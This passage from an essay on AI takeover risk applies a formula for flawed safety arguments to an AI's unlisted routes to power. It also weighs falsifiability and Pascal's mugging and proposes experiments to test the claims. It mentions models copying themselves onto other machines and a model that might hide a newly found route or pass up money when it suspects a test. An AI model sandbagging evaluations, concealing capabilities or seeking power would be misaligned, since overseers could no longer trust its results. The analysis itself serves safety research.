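Such flaws aren't rare. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. They understood the physics but had left lithium-7's reactions out of their model, and those reactions turned out to supply most of the energy.

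Ord and colleagues' main examples are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. An analysis for one American collider used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The collider had run for five years before other researchers noticed a gap in its safety case. They fixed the gap and still found the risk to be tiny, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a risk below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider. That figure can't be taken at face value, because nobody is reliable enough to justify such confidence.

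We can use the formula for an AI that tries to take over. Let X be the event that it succeeds, and let A mean that people's list of routes is complete. Suppose we are 70% confident in the list. If it is complete, we give the AI a 1% chance, and if it isn't, we give it 20%. Then

P(X) = 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.007 + 0.06 = 6.7%

Nearly nine-tenths of this comes from the routes that nobody has listed. If we halved the 1%, the answer would fall only to about 6.4%, and if we blocked every known route perfectly, it would still be 6%. Changing the 20% makes far more difference:

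| AI's chance of success if the list is incomplete | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 15.7% |
| 90% | 27.7% |

Nobody can measure the number in the first column. It depends on how many routes people have missed, how easily an AI would find them, and how well they would work. Ord and colleagues likewise say that the hardest part of their formula to estimate is the chance of disaster when an argument fails. The 6.7% is calculated from a number that has to be guessed, so it is mostly a guess.

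The formula is still useful because it shows where people disagree. Two people could agree on every known route and still give answers of 1% and 28% because they disagree about unknown routes. Without the formula, they might argue about the known routes instead, such as whether an AI could rent a laboratory.

An incomplete analysis can also exaggerate the danger, because people who list an AI's routes to power may overlook obstacles as well as other routes. For example, they may forget how rarely strangers do what an email tells them. If someone estimates the risk at one in a billion, the true risk can hardly be lower. If the estimate is 1%, the true risk can be somewhat lower, and if it is 50%, the true risk can be as far below the estimate as above it. Doubt about our own reasoning should therefore make confident people less confident, including people who are sure that AI will take over.

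The formula is little help for a far superhuman AI, because we would be almost certain that our list was incomplete. With only 1% confidence that it was complete, the answer would be 19.8%, almost the same as the 20% we started with. A separate argument that doesn't depend on the list would help more. Ord and colleagues praise a later collider report for offering several arguments in turn, each of which would still hold if the one before it failed. One argument of this kind is that an AI needs people to maintain its power supply, which applies to every route until robots can do the work.

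### Can anything refute a fear of the unknown?

If we can always appeal to a route nobody has imagined, it seems that no evidence could reassure us. Adams calls these worries "at best not falsifiable enough to justify extreme measures", such as banning whole branches of computing research. The same reasoning could apparently justify any fear, even that dropping a pencil would destroy the world in some way nobody has thought of.

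Ord and colleagues reply that we know of no way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two fears cancel out. Fears about AI don't cancel out so easily, because we know part of how AI could cause a disaster. Models have copied themselves onto other machines and broken into companies. But AI might also prevent disasters, for example by helping to stop a pandemic, so not building it carries unimagined risks too. This means we can't judge which choice is safer from the possibility of unimagined outcomes alone.

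Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous loss outweighs everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are, but the reply is partly circular, since many of those probabilities include a guess like the 20% above. The paper's comparison with the space shuttle *Challenger* is more helpful. The engineers who warned against launching it in 1986 were right, and although they had no large statistical trials, they had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights. A warning about AI deserves more attention when there have been partial failures like that.

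We can also test a fear of unlisted routes more easily than Adams suggests, if we say in advance how often a search should find one. Suppose we think there is a 30% chance that the list is incomplete, and that if it is, a well-equipped team of people and AI models would have a 30% chance of finding a missing route. If ten independent teams found nothing, the chance that the list was incomplete would fall to about 1.2%, and the overall risk in the earlier example would fall from 6.7% to 1.2%. Anyone who still gave the original figure after that would need to explain why.

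No number of searches would uncover a plan that people couldn't recognise, so Adams is right about that part of the fear. That part could still be true, but a government that acts on it is relying on a judgement that no search can check in advance.

### Bus timetables and superintelligence

Some people also complain that others treat intelligence as magic. The limits in this section partly answer that complaint, because they include things an AI couldn't do, such as predict the thirteenth bounce.

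Venkatesh Rao's *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* goes further, arguing that the fears are too confused to be true or false. In this view, words such as "consciousness" and "general intelligence" point vaguely at something in human experience, and adding "super" to them produces what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called nonsense. Rao thinks people see a program calculate more moves ahead than they do and conclude that it has more of some general quality. He objects that a printed bus timetable, which "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, would then be smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

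Rao is right that a single scale of intelligence is misleading, because it would hide how much AI's results differ between mathematics, forecasting and office work. Rao's other condition for a special fear of AI is that there must be something it is like to be the AI, as there is for a bat. That condition seems unnecessary. Leela doesn't need an inner life to win at chess without a rook, and losing control of a power station to a program does about as much harm if the program feels nothing.

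Tarsney's definition of power avoids the problem because it mentions only outcomes and how likely an agent can make them. It does assume that an AI has consistent goals, and we may be projecting that human trait onto it. We can check this by blocking the AI's usual route to an outcome and seeing whether it looks for another or continues with a fixed procedure.

### Results that should change people's minds

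Both sides make claims that experiments could weaken, and the table gives a test for each.

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI gains little from extra intelligence in long-range plans | Firms run by AI repeatedly beat firms with human leaders and the same AI tools, over several years |
| Capable agents seek power whatever their goals | Agents with many different goals pass up cheap, safe chances to gain money or access |
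| People's lists leave out important routes | Stronger models keep searching and find no workable route that experts had missed |
| "Superintelligence" has no clear meaning | One system leads people at many unrelated tasks, including new ones, and finds another way when somebody blocks it |

The second and third tests have the same weakness as the vending-machine test, because a model that suspected it was being tested might leave the money alone or choose not to report a new route it had found. Researchers could check for this by hiding a known route in the material and seeing whether the model reported it.

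The results also apply only to the models tested. If this year's models found nothing new in a hundred searches, we could be fairly relaxed about them, but we would have to repeat the searches with the next models. At some point, models might propose routes that no expert could judge, and we would then learn nothing from the searches. Developers could at least watch for that point by recording how often experts can tell a plan that works from one that doesn't.
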